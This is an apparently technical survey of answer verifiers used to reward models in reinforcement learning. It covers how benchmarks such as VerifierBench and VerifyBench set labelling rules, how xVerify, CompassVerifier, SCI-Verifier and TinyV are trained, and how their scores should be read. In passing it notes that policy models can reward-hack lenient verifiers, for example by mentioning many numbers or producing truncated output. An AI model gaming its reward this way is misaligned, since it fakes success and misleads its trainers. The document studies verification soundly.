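All the groups that state a rule reject a response that derives 2.5 but boxes 25, and Li and colleagues do so explicitly. In a similar example published by Yan and colleagues, the question asks how many positive and negative integers 12 is a multiple of. The response finds six of each but boxes 6 instead of 12, and the annotators labelled it incorrect. This rule seems right for training too, because a verifier that searched the working for a correct number would reward responses that mention many numbers.

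### Where VerifierBench's rules conflict

VerifierBench has the most detailed rules, so it also has the most cases where two rules apply at once, such as the answer "9 km/h". Two patterns accept any answer that is equal after unit conversion and make no exception for questions that name a unit. Another pattern rejects a formula that ignores a required output format, even if it is equivalent to the reference. Read strictly, that pattern doesn't apply to a speed, because it concerns formulas. But almost everywhere else in the list, an explicit requirement in the question takes precedence.

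The unit patterns accept any answer that equals the reference after conversion, so they accept "9 km/h" as an answer to "Convert 9 km/h to metres per second", even though it only repeats the question. A better rule is probably to accept other units unless the question makes the unit part of the task. Annotators would have to judge this for each question, and two careful annotators could easily disagree.

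Multi-part questions have a similar problem. Under one pattern, a response is correct if it answers every part correctly somewhere in its reasoning, even if the answers don't appear together at the end. Under another, a response is incorrect if its number of final answers doesn't match the number in the reference. A response that solves parts (a), (b) and (c) in turn but ends with only "(c) 12" fits both patterns, which give it opposite labels.

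The prompts that Liu and colleagues wrote for language models also have different rules for rounding. If the reference is 3.14 and the response is 3.149, the published pattern rejects the response because it rounds to 3.15. Two of the prompts use the phrase "when rounded appropriately", which suggests the same result. A third accepts the response because it allows a tolerance of 1% and the response is off by only 0.3%. These appear to be the prompts that DeepSeek-V3 received in the second round of voting. If so, some responses may have reached the benchmark because the prompts had different rules rather than because the responses were hard to read.

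### Inferring the rules of VerifyBench (Yan)

The written instructions from Yan and colleagues have three steps: check the answer type, check whether each response is correct, and click "Next". The hour of video training may have covered equivalence, but the published material doesn't show whether it did. The remaining evidence on how equivalence was handled is the judge prompt and the examples, which aren't always consistent with each other.

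The most useful examples are four cases in which gpt-oss, a family of open models from OpenAI, disagreed with the human labels. The researchers present these disagreements as errors by the model.

In one case, a girl picks five apples and leaves six on the tree, and the question asks for the difference. The reference answer is 1, but the annotators accepted a response of −1. VerifierBench has a similar pattern for decreases, where the sign may depend only on how the change is written. But the only instruction in the judge prompt that supports accepting a wrong sign here is a vague one to ignore irrelevant "symbols".

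Another question is about the range of a hyperbola's eccentricity. The reference is e ≥ (√5 + 1)/2 and the response gives e ≥ √((3 + √5)/2). These are equal, because squaring (√5 + 1)/2 gives (3 + √5)/2. The model derived this equality and accepted the response, but the human label is "incorrect". The annotators most likely made a mistake. The label is hard to defend as a strict rule about simplification, because the same paper criticises models for rejecting unsimplified expressions that are equivalent to the reference.

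The third case is a logic puzzle about the colour of a lion. The reference answer is "yellow", and the response says that yellow is possible but not explicitly stated. The annotators accepted this response, but the model did not. In a similar puzzle elsewhere in the paper, a response that said it could not determine the colour was labelled incorrect. So naming the right colour seems to be enough, even if the response doesn't commit to it. VerifierBench would probably reject both responses, since one of its patterns rejects responses that reason at length and never give a clear answer.

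In the remaining case, the annotators had labelled a response as incorrect, but the model accepted it because it listed the same three true statements as the reference. If the model quoted the response accurately, that label also looks wrong.

None of the four examples is a clear case of a model failing to compare two answers. They were chosen for illustration, so they can't show how common such labels are, but they suggest that some of the "errors" on this benchmark are disputes over rules or mistakes by annotators.

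VerifyBench-Hard also has puzzling examples. One asks for the second derivative of cos x − sin x at π/6. The response correctly gives (1 − √3)/2 but is labeled "incorrect", so either the reference or the label must be wrong. Another asks whether an investigation team had sufficient resources, with "no" as the reference. The response, "No, the context does not provide enough information", means that it can't tell, but the annotators accepted it, apparently because it contains the word "no".

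Liu and colleagues ran several models on VerifyBench-Hard with both their own prompt and the benchmark's. DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.8% with their prompt and 78.6% with the benchmark's, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 78.5% to below 64%. This suggests indirectly that the labels follow a stricter standard than the benchmark's prompt. But the comparison is confounded. In this set, 71% of the responses are wrong, so almost any prompt that makes a model reject more will raise its accuracy. The prompts also differ in other ways, such as whether they ask the model to reason before giving a verdict.

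### The "invalid" label

VerifierBench is the only one of these benchmarks with a third label, "invalid". Four of the label's seven patterns concern the response, which may break off, repeat itself until no answer is identifiable, consist mostly of garbled text, or contain a request for more information or internet access instead of an answer. In one example, the response to a question about the heat transfer coefficient of a falling droplet of molten lead stops mid-word partway through the calculation.

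Liu and colleagues argue that counting such responses as ordinary wrong answers distorts a model's evaluation, because the responses may not reflect its ability to solve the problem. They also think these responses are especially open to reward hacking in training, so a verifier needs to recognise them.

The other three patterns concern the item itself: a badly damaged question, a badly damaged reference, or a number of reference answers that doesn't match the number of sub-questions. Labeling these items "invalid" conflicts with the prompts, which all tell the judge that the question is valid and the reference is always correct. A judge that follows this instruction can't call an item invalid because of a faulty reference. The researchers also count "invalid" as "incorrect" in their main results, so if a response agrees with a damaged reference, a judge that accepts it as instructed gets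 a false positive. The paper doesn't report how many of the 199 invalid items are of this kind.

The line between "invalid" and "incorrect" is thin in places. A response that reasons at length and concludes that the question is unanswerable is incorrect, but one that asks for more information is invalid. Truncation can also blur the line between "invalid" and "correct". Under one of the prompts, the judge must label any response that stops mid-sentence as invalid before looking at the answer. A response that boxes the right answer and then breaks off in a closing remark is therefore invalid under that prompt but correct under xVerify's definition.

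Annotators for VerifyBench (Yan) can mark an item "invalid", but this only removes the item, so the finished benchmark has no "invalid" label. For training, it also makes more sense to remove a question with a faulty reference than to give every response to it a reward of 0.

### What the benchmarks exclude

Yan et al. and Liu et al. both exclude proofs and open-ended questions. A proof has no short final answer to compare with a reference. Yan et al. suggest checking proofs with formal languages such as Lean 4, in which a computer can verify every step. An open-ended question may have many good answers that look nothing like the reference.

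VerifierBench also excludes numerical answers whose acceptable margin of error is unclear. This makes the labels more reliable but removes a kind of question that is common in physics and engineering. A verifier in use still has to decide whether a response of 9.81 matches a reference of 9.8, and a high score on VerifierBench is weak evidence that it will decide well. The researchers leave such cases to future work.

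None of these benchmarks gives partial credit, so a response that solves three of four parts gets the same label as one that solves none. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their labels.

### The highest meaningful score

If annotators disagree about the labels, even a perfect verifier can't be expected to score 100%. The score it can be expected to reach depends on why they disagree. Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.88 to 0.92, which allows a rough calculation of this limit if the figure is the share of items on which two annotators agreed.

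Suppose first that all disagreements are slips, and that each annotator makes them independently at a rate e. Two annotators then disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the items. For this to equal 8% to 12%, e must be between 4.2% and 6.4%. If a reviewer with the same error rate settles the disagreements, the final label is wrong only when at least two of the three people slip:

share of wrong labels = 3e² − 2e³

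This comes to between 0.5% and 1.2%, so a perfect verifier would score about 99%.

But many of the cases above aren't slips. Whether "9 km/h" answers a question that asks for metres per second is a matter of policy, and a third opinion doesn't make one answer true. Suppose instead that every disputed item has two defensible labels and the reviewer's choice between them is as good as a coin toss. A verifier that reads every answer perfectly but follows its own sensible rules would then lose half of the disputed items and score 94% to 96%. (If the agreement figure is Cohen's kappa, the range is 97% to 98%.)

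The real limit is probably between these two extremes. The best overall accuracy in that paper, from July 2025, is Qwen3-14B's 91.11%, which leaves room for improvement under either assumption. In chemistry, however, xVerify-9B-C reached 96.48% when given only the boxed answers, so there may be little left to measure.

A verifier can still score above the limit if it learns how a particular benchmark settles its disputed cases. CompassVerifier could have done this, since it was trained on VerifierBench's error patterns. Such gains may not carry over to a benchmark that settles such cases differently.

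The best published score on VerifyBench (Yan) is 95.85%, by gpt-oss-120b. It made 83 errors, one fewer than Qwen3-32B, so a single mistaken label, like the one on the hyperbola question, is enough to change which model ranks first.

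## How are xVerify, CompassVerifier and other trained verifiers made?

Trained verifiers are general language models fine-tuned on examples that each contain a question, a reference answer, a response and the label the model should learn to produce. Training methods differ mainly in where the difficult examples come from and whether the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

### xVerify

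Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 14 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from five families, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. They used several families because language models acting as judges tend to favour models from their own family. Each model's name includes its size, so xVerify-7B-I has 7 billion parameters.

An xVerify model reads the question, the whole response and the reference answer, and outputs only "Correct" or "Incorrect". It doesn't need a text pattern to extract the final answer first, a step where many rule-based verifiers fail. The prompt includes a few instructions, such as to judge the last answer when the response corrects an earlier one.

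The models trained for one pass over the 43,204 training examples in VAR, most of which have labels from GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues used QLoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that compresses the original weights, leaves them fixed and trains a small correction to them. Apart from a scaling factor, it replaces each weight matrix W with

W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices with an inner dimension of 8. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together hold only 65,536.

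The table gives the accuracy of five of the 14 models and of GPT-4o on VAR's two test sets, from April 2025.

| Verifier | Test set | Generalisation set | Mathematics in the generalisation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 96.85% | 95.53% | 91.94% |
| xVerify-3B-Ib | 97.27% | 96.23% | 94.15% |
| xVerify-7B-I | 97.50% | 96.37% | 94.87% |
| xVerify-14B-Ia | 97.16% | 96.65% | 95.74% |
| xVerify-32B-I | 97.40% | 96.60% | 95.59% |
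| GPT-4o | 96.39% | 96.18% | 94.76% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 96.95% | 95.92% | 94.71% |

Model size makes little difference on the test set. Chen and colleagues suggest that models above 7B overfit the training data, but the gap between the 7B and 32B models is about six responses out of 6,122, too small to need an explanation. Size matters more for mathematics from unfamiliar datasets. The smallest model's 91.94% accuracy there is less impressive than it looks. Its accuracy and F1 score (80.0%) together imply that only about a fifth of those responses are correct, so a verifier that rejected every response would score about 80%.

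xVerify-7B-I beats GPT-4o without reasoning by 1.1 points on the test set but by only 0.2 points, or about 12 responses, on the generalisation set. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from familiarity with the datasets. Matching GPT-4o with a model that runs on a single graphics card is still a useful result.

A model trained mostly on GPT-4o's labels can beat GPT-4o because those labels combine two GPT-4o verdicts with human corrections, which makes them better than a single verdict. Training can also teach the model conventions that the prompt leaves out. For example, under the guidelines for VAR's annotators, the option text decides when a multiple-choice response's option letter and option text conflict. GPT-4o's prompt as a judge has no such rule.

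Short verdicts also make xVerify fast. In a timing test on 200 responses of each question type, the xVerify models averaged 34 to 95 seconds per type. Older judge models, many of which write a critique along with a score, took between 131 and 2,847 seconds.

### CompassVerifier

Liu and colleagues made CompassVerifier from the 3B, 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. They updated all the weights in one pass over 96,832 examples, rather than training a small correction to the weights. Each model outputs a single letter that marks an answer as correct, incorrect or invalid.

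More than half of the examples (54,420) are responses from the VerifierBench pool on which DeepSeek-V3's verdicts agreed. Liu and colleagues then used three kinds of augmentation to cover cases where they expected a verifier trained on this data to fail.

**Error-driven adversarial augmentation** added 24,294 examples. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to help find recurring error patterns in the annotators' reasons. For each pattern, they made templates describing the kind of question and the kind of mistake in the response, and DeepSeek-V3 used them to write new examples. Many of these are borderline cases in which a person would accept a response with a small flaw but an ordinary verifier would reject it. Although the method is called adversarial, its errors come from a fixed batch of responses, not from a search for inputs that fool the current verifier. It therefore covers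 only the kinds of mistake that appeared in that batch.

**Complex formula augmentation** added 18,118 examples from 14 scientific and engineering disciplines. The researchers put each reference answer into a standard form, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote one to three equivalent versions, such as √2/2 for 1/√2 or 0.375 for 3/8. A symbolic algebra program checked every version, and experts reviewed some. This check keeps wrong formulas out of the training data, but it probably also excludes equivalences that the algebra program can't confirm, which are the ones where a language model would help most.

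Formula augmentation teaches the model to accept equivalent forms of an answer. The error-driven examples usefully counterbalance this by including questions that ask for the simplest form, where equivalence isn't enough.

**Generalisability augmentation** varies the prompts and responses in the training data. The researchers used language models to paraphrase the judge prompts and change their structure and level of detail, and mixed the versions at random during training. They also altered long responses from reasoning models by removing parts of the reasoning, such as the first 20%, 40% or 60%, and replacing the markers around it. The aim was to keep the verdict from depending on a particular prompt or layout.

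Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the first two methods on the 7B model with an ablation, which leaves out parts of a system to see how much each contributes. The scores, from August 2025, are averages over VerifierBench's four subject areas.

| Version of the 7B model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without verifier training | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| CompassVerifier without either method | 84.0% | 79.8% |
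| With formula augmentation | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| With error-driven augmentation | 86.4% | 82.0% |
| With both | 87.5% | 83.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the basic training examples, which add 26 points of accuracy. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because responses were selected for VerifierBench based on disagreements among models that included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Even so, the two augmentations together add much less, only 3.5 points.

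The two methods add 2.7 and 2.4 points separately, but together they add less than the sum of 5.1. This suggests that they partly fix the same errors, although Liu and colleagues call them synergistic. Each method also increased the amount of training data, and the ablation has no version with the same number of extra ordinary examples, so some of the gain may come from the extra data alone.

The ablation does not vary generalisability augmentation, so the evidence for it comes from tests with unfamiliar prompts. On VerifyBench-Hard, CompassVerifier-32B scored 89.7% with its own prompt and 86.8% with the benchmark's prompt, which xVerify and a verifier from Tencent could not follow. However, in *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), CompassVerifier-7B fell from 87.5% to 80.3% on the same benchmark when given a modified version of xVerify's prompt. The augmentation seems to help,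 but changing the prompt can still lower accuracy by more than the first two augmentations raise it.

### Other trained verifiers

Tencent's Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR and the verifier that Ma and colleagues released with *General-Reasoner* in 2025 are both small models trained on the verdicts of a larger one, a method called distillation. In the VerifierBench tests by Liu and colleagues, Tencent's verifier did better than xVerify on mathematics but worse on general reasoning and knowledge. Zheng and colleagues say the *General-Reasoner* verifier has some ability to reason about equivalence across subjects.

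SCI-Verifier, which Zheng and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, always reasons before giving a verdict. Its 4B and 8B versions are built on Qwen3 base models and trained in two stages.

In the first stage, larger models write out their reasoning about many responses, and the small model learns to imitate it. To keep this reasoning short and useful, the researchers used only the concluding summary from models that think at length and discarded long or disorganised output from the others.

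The second stage is reinforcement learning with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. SCI-Verifier writes several judgments of the same response and earns a reward when its verdict matches the label. The training set has equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, so the model can't gain by favouring the more common label. A penalty discourages long reasoning:

- Up to a length L, the penalty is 0.
- Over the next B tokens, it grows steadily from 0 to a maximum of λ.
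- Beyond L + B tokens, the reward is minus infinity.

For example, if L is 1,000, B is 500 and λ is 1, a judgment of 1,250 tokens loses 0.5. (A working program must replace minus infinity with a finite number or drop the judgment, because GRPO needs the average reward of the group.)

Zheng and colleagues found that the first stage alone gave good results and that both stages gave the best. Reinforcement learning without the first stage did poorly, perhaps because the base model needs examples of how to judge before rewards can improve its judgments. Imitating the larger models' full reasoning gave no better accuracy than imitating the short version, but it made the output much longer.

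### Short verdicts or reasoning

Zheng and colleagues also recorded how many tokens each verifier wrote per verdict. These are some of their results on VerifierBench, from September 2025.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 78.03% | 1 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 85.56% | 1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 89.88% | 1 |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 92.37% | 703 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 93.01% | 637 |
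| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 88.36% | 5,044 |

SCI-Verifier-4B beats a CompassVerifier eight times its size, but the two differ in base model and training data as well as in reasoning, and SCI-Verifier's base model is newer. In a fairer test, Zheng and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with and without reasoning, and they report that performance dropped substantially without it.

General models also seem to verify answers better when they reason first. On VerifierBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 66.6% when Liu and colleagues asked for an immediate verdict and 82.6% when Zheng and colleagues let it reason. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 59.1% to 85.6%. The two papers used different prompts and may have averaged their scores differently, but this probably explains only a small part of the gains, because their scores for CompassVerifier differ by less than 3 points.

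Reasoning barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy on VAR. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points on the test set and fell by 0.3 on the generalisation set, while the cost of judging the test set rose from $13.09 to $20.15. VAR's responses weren't selected for being disputed, so most are probably easy enough to judge without reasoning. Reasoning seems to help mainly on the hard cases that VerifierBench collects.

Longer reasoning doesn't always improve verification. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary version on both VerifierBench and SCI-VerifyBench, but scored 1.6 points higher on VerifierBench and 1.2 points lower on SCI-VerifyBench. Checking an answer against a reference usually takes only a conversion or a few lines of algebra, so a short justification is probably enough.

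The number of tokens a verifier generates while reasoning matters most in training, where it may judge a thousand responses at every step. Responses in SCI-VerifyBench average 2,980 tokens, and SCI-Verifier-8B wrote an average of 491 tokens to judge each one. With a policy of similar size, the verifier would therefore add about a sixth to the tokens the system generates. Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote 4,601 tokens per verdict on the same benchmark, more than the average response it was judging. A verifier that outputs only a one-token verdict still has to read the response, but models process existing text much faster than they generate new text.

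In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small verifier, one with reasoning and one without. They decided against using the reasoning version for reinforcement learning because it was too slow.

### Rules first, then a model

The hybrid that Huang and colleagues tested is cheaper, because its model checks only the responses that the rules reject. Suppose the rules accept 80% of correct responses and 1% of wrong ones. The model then accepts 90% of the correct responses and 10% of the wrong ones among those that remain. If the rules accept a share *a* of some group and the model accepts a share *b* of the rest, the combined acceptance rate is

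a + (1 − a) × b

For correct responses, this is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.98. For wrong responses, it is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.109.

| | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Youden's index (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 80% | 1% | 0.79 |
| Rules, then model | 98% | 10.9% | 0.871 |

The model recovers 90% of the correct responses that the rules missed, but the system then accepts almost eleven times as many wrong ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the policy is right. In a batch of 100 correct and 900 wrong responses, the rules alone accept 80 correct and 9 wrong ones, so precision is 90%. With the model, the system accepts 98 correct and 98 wrong ones, so half of the rewards go to wrong responses. In a batch of 600 correct and 400 wrong responses, adding the model lowers precision only from 99% to 93%.

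In this example, adding the model raises J if it accepts fewer than about 18% of the wrong responses that reach it (0.18 / 0.99). That rate has to be measured on responses that the rules rejected. The model's error rates on a whole benchmark may differ considerably, because the rules have already removed most of the easy correct answers.

The computation saved also varies. The model has to read 911 of the 1,000 responses in the first batch, but only 516 in the second. Running the rules first saves very little on questions that the policy usually gets wrong.

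### TinyV

Xu and colleagues tested this design in reinforcement learning. They used Prime Verifier, a rule-based verifier common in training software, and had the TinyV model review the answers it rejected.

Their paper is also the source of the audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. The researchers counted a rejected response as correct only if Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini both accepted it, as both did for 87,000 responses. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

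The paper's abstract wrongly presents the 38.5% as a share of all responses, but the audit gives a lower limit for the false-negative rate. Of about a million responses, Prime Verifier can have accepted at most about 774,000, so it rejected at least 10% of the correct ones. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the reference or the response. In training runs on harder questions, about 20% of all responses, on average, were correct but rejected.

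TinyV is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Its 159,000 training examples are split evenly between correct and wrong answers. Some are real responses that Prime Verifier had rejected, and others contain equivalent answers that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote in a different form. These examples suit TinyV because it is run only on responses that the rules reject. Its input is the question, the reference answer and the response's final answer, while xVerify's input includes the whole response. The shorter input takes less compute, but TinyV can't recover an answer that the policy failed to put in a box.

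Xu and colleagues trained two 7B models with GRPO on 5,000 questions, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV added. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | 62.65% | 69.08% |
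| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% | 79.80% | 80.80% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | 48.19% | 53.01% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% | 38.04% | 37.00% |

The clear gains are on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions chosen because their answers are hard to check. The other results are mixed. The AMC percentages suggest a test of 83 questions, which would mean that one model got one fewer question right with TinyV and the other got four more. Across the three standard tests, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

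The grading may have affected this pattern. Xu and colleagues used a language model to grade HardVerify-Math but used Prime Verifier for the other three tests. Training with Prime Verifier alone favors answers written in forms that Prime Verifier accepts, while training with TinyV doesn't. Scores on those three tests may therefore understate what the policy trained with TinyV learned.

The extra verifier added only 6% to the cost of training. Xu and colleagues also tried to avoid false negatives by training only on questions whose answers are easy for rules to check. With 5,000 such questions, the two models reached just 53.01% and 55.82% on HardVerify-Math. But the TinyV runs used questions on which Prime Verifier was known to reject correct answers, so those runs are close to a best case for TinyV. TinyV would have far fewer mistakes to correct on questions with plain numerical answers.

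## How well does each kind of verifier score, and how should the scores be read?

On VerifyBench (Yan), several general LLM judges reach about 95% accuracy, and most trained verifiers score a few points lower. On responses that models disagree about, the accuracy of most general judges drops much further than that of trained verifiers. Part of this pattern comes from how the benchmarks were built, so the raw scores need some correction before they can be used to judge the verifiers.

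The table gives accuracy on four benchmarks, from papers first published between May and August 2025. A dash means the paper gives no score.

| Verifier | VerifyBench (Yan) | VerifyBench-Hard | VerifyBench (Li) | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify 0.8.0 | 66.95% | 76.0% | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.85% | 87.9% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.15% | 86.6% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 94.75% | 79.7% | – | 79.1% |
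| GPT-4o | 93.15% | 72.6% | – | 76.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | – | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.80% | 71.8% | 84.69% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 91.11% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 83.25% | 54.7% | – | – |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 82.50% | 78.1% | 88.64% | 79.8% |
| xVerify-8B-I | 91.95% | 83.1% | 90.06% | 80.8% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 91.75% | 85.9% | – | 87.5% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.55% | 87.9% | – | 90.8% |
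| *Rejecting everything* | 50% | 70.9% | about 48% | 61.2% |

The test conditions differ between columns. On VerifierBench, Liu and colleagues asked every model for an immediate verdict, which puts models that normally reason first at a disadvantage. The scores for VerifyBench (Li) are for verifiers that read the full response and could write up to 4,000 tokens. The GPT-4o scores on the first two benchmarks are for the November 2024 version, and the one on VerifierBench is for the August 2024 version.

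The text of the paper by Yan and colleagues gives 72.4% as the highest accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard, but the highest in their results table is 87.9%. The lower figure is probably left over from an earlier version with fewer verifiers.

### Rejecting everything

The last row of the table follows from the label counts. VerifyBench-Hard has 709 wrong responses out of 1,000, so a program that rejected every response would score 70.9%. Of the 21 general LLM judges that Yan and colleagues tested on this set, only eight beat that score, Qwen3-8B matched it, and the other twelve, including the very large Qwen3-235B-A22B (70.6%), scored lower.

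These twelve judges may still be able to tell correct responses from wrong ones. A judge that can do so can easily score below 70.9% if it accepts most correct responses and a fair number of wrong ones. But GPT-4o's 72.6% and Math-Verify's 76.0% are much less impressive than they sound. Math-Verify could get its score by accepting only 51 of the 291 correct responses and none of the wrong ones.

On VerifierBench, a verifier that rejects every answer scores 61.2% if "invalid" counts as incorrect, as it does in the main results. The published averages weight the four subjects equally, so the baseline for them is slightly different, between 61% and 63% based on the accuracy and F1 figures for each subject. Four of the twelve general models score below that range.

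VerifyBench (Li) appears to balance correct and wrong responses overall, but not within each subject. By the inferred counts, most of the scored physics responses are correct, while most in the other three subjects are wrong. A verifier that accepted every physics response and rejected all others would score about 71%.

F1 helps here because a verifier that rejects everything has an F1 of 0. Together with accuracy and the share of correct responses, it's also enough to work out both error rates. Let *p* be the share of responses that are correct, *e* the share of verdicts that are wrong, and *t* the share of responses that are correct and accepted. Then

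t = F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1))

and recall is t / p. The remaining errors are wrong responses that the verifier accepted.

For example, Liu and colleagues report 89.7% accuracy and an F1 of 81.1% for CompassVerifier-32B on VerifyBench-Hard. So *e* is 0.103, *t* is 0.221, and recall is 0.221 / 0.291, or 76%. The verifier's errors therefore consist of correct responses it rejected (7.0% of the set) and wrong responses it accepted (3.3% of the set, or 4.7% of all wrong responses).

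Applying the same calculation to the other verifiers in that test gives the following figures. Only the accuracy column comes directly from the paper.

| Verifier on VerifyBench-Hard | Accuracy | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 89.7% | 76% | 5% | 0.71 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 88.1% | 77% | 7% | 0.70 |
| xVerify-8B-I | 83.2% | 70% | 11% | 0.58 |
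| xVerify-0.5B-I | 77.9% | 74% | 21% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.8% | 51% | 6% | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 78.5% | 60% | 14% | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.4% | 39% | 24% | 0.15 |

DeepSeek-V3 is almost four points more accurate than the smallest xVerify model, but it has a lower Youden's index because it rejects about half of the correct responses. Its strictness raises its accuracy because most responses in the set are wrong, and it would lose some of that gain on a balanced set.

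With Liu and colleagues' prompt, every general model in the table is more likely to misjudge a correct response than a wrong one. This also complicates both research groups' view that language models accept wrong answers too readily.

### The effect of choosing disputed responses

Five judges split three to two on every response in VerifyBench-Hard, so two or three of them were right each time. Their average accuracy on those votes therefore had to be between 40% and 60%, whatever the correct labels were.

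In the results table, the same five models score 48.5%, 54.7%, 62.4%, 65.4% and 71.8%, an average of 60.6%. That is slightly above the limit, so the published scores can't come from exactly the same verdicts as the filter. The models would tend to score higher on a second run, because some responses entered the set only because a judge made a mistake the first time. The average is still about where the filter put it, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how good these five models are.

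This effect can be large. Suppose five judges are each 95% accurate and make mistakes independently. They split three to two on about 2.3% of responses. If a benchmark keeps only those responses, the five judges average 59% on it, while a sixth judge with the same accuracy, whose mistakes are independent of theirs, still scores 95%.

Real judges make many of the same mistakes, so scores also fall for models outside the panel. GPT-4o, which wasn't on the panel, drops by 20.6 points between the two sets. Qwen3-8B, also not on the panel, drops by 23.1, nearly as much as Qwen3-32B, which was on it. Verifiers that work differently lose less. xVerify-8B-I drops by 8.9 points, and Math-Verify gains 9.1, although much of that gain comes from the larger share of wrong responses.

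This makes it risky to compare a general judge with a trained verifier on VerifyBench-Hard alone. xVerify-0.5B-I scores 6.3 points higher than Qwen3-32B there but 13.3 points lower on the balanced set. As an illustration, if 2% of a policy's responses were like the hard set and the rest were like the balanced set, Qwen3-32B would judge 95.3% of them correctly and xVerify-0.5B-I would judge 82.4% correctly.

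VerifierBench has a similar problem because its first filter removed responses on which three Qwen2.5 models agreed. When three judges disagree on a two-way verdict, one or two of them must be right, so their average accuracy has to be between 33% and 67%. These limits aren't exact, because Math-Verify also voted on a small part of the data and the models may have been able to answer "invalid". The three models average 59.7% in the published results, but because of the filter, these low scores don't show that models of this size are bad verifiers in general.

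The second filter removed responses on which DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict under several prompts. This should have lowered DeepSeek-V3's score too, yet the model scored 79.1%, the second-best result among the general models. The test used a different prompt and possibly a later version of the model, either of which could have raised the score.

### CompassVerifier's advantage on VerifierBench

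CompassVerifier-32B leads GPT-4.1 by almost ten points on VerifierBench, but the comparison favors CompassVerifier because much of its training data came from the pipeline that produced the benchmark. It could therefore learn which kinds of response the benchmark contains and how the annotators settle doubtful cases.

CompassVerifier-32B leads xVerify-8B-I by 10.0 points on VerifierBench, but by only 4.8 on VerifyBench-Hard and 0.6 on VerifyBench (Yan), where ten general judges beat both. The lead could shrink this way if part of it came from shared data, or if CompassVerifier were better at hard cases, since the balanced set has fewer of them. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

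The three-label results more clearly suggest that learning the benchmark's conventions improves a verifier's score. When the models also have to tell "invalid" from "incorrect", GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 76.4% to 67.7% and GPT-4.1's from 81.1% to 74.4%, while CompassVerifier-32B loses only 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues found that general models often fail to notice repetition and truncation, which is a real weakness. But the line between "invalid" and "incorrect" is partly this benchmark's own convention, and CompassVerifier is the only one of these models trained on it.

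Shared data can't explain the whole result, though, because CompassVerifier-32B ties with gpt-oss-120b for first place on VerifyBench-Hard, which a different group built and labelled. It also beats some much larger general models there, including DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. SCI-Verifier has since overtaken it on VerifierBench.

### Which answers cause the most errors

VerifyBench (Yan) is the best place to compare types of answer, because each type has equal numbers of correct and wrong responses.

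| Verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 85.6% | 75.6% | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 91.4% |
| xVerify-8B-I | 93.8% | 89.6% | 95.2% | 89.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 94.2% | 89.8% | 96.8% | 89.4% |

Math-Verify does barely better than chance on multiple-choice and string answers. It was built to parse mathematics, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it checks mathematical answers, but they are a reason not to use it alone on mixed data. A safer design lets the rules return no verdict when they don't apply, as *AutoVerifier* (2026) does, and passes those responses to a model.

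The model-based verifiers do worst on expressions and strings, and among these, equations are particularly difficult. GPT-4o judges 78.1% of equations correctly and Qwen3-32B 87.5%, compared with 98.0% for both on sets. Strings that a response can paraphrase are harder than strings that require a specific word, and GPT-4o also does relatively badly (87.1%) on questions with several numerical answers. Some of these groups are small. The percentages are consistent with 64 responses for equations and 62 for questions with several numerical answers, so one verdict changes the score by about 1.6 points.

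Yan and colleagues examined the responses that caused the most errors and concluded that models often misunderstand what the question requires. Models may reject the right values because they are in a different order, even when order doesn't matter. They also tend to reject an unsimplified expression because it looks different from the reference, without checking whether the two are equal.

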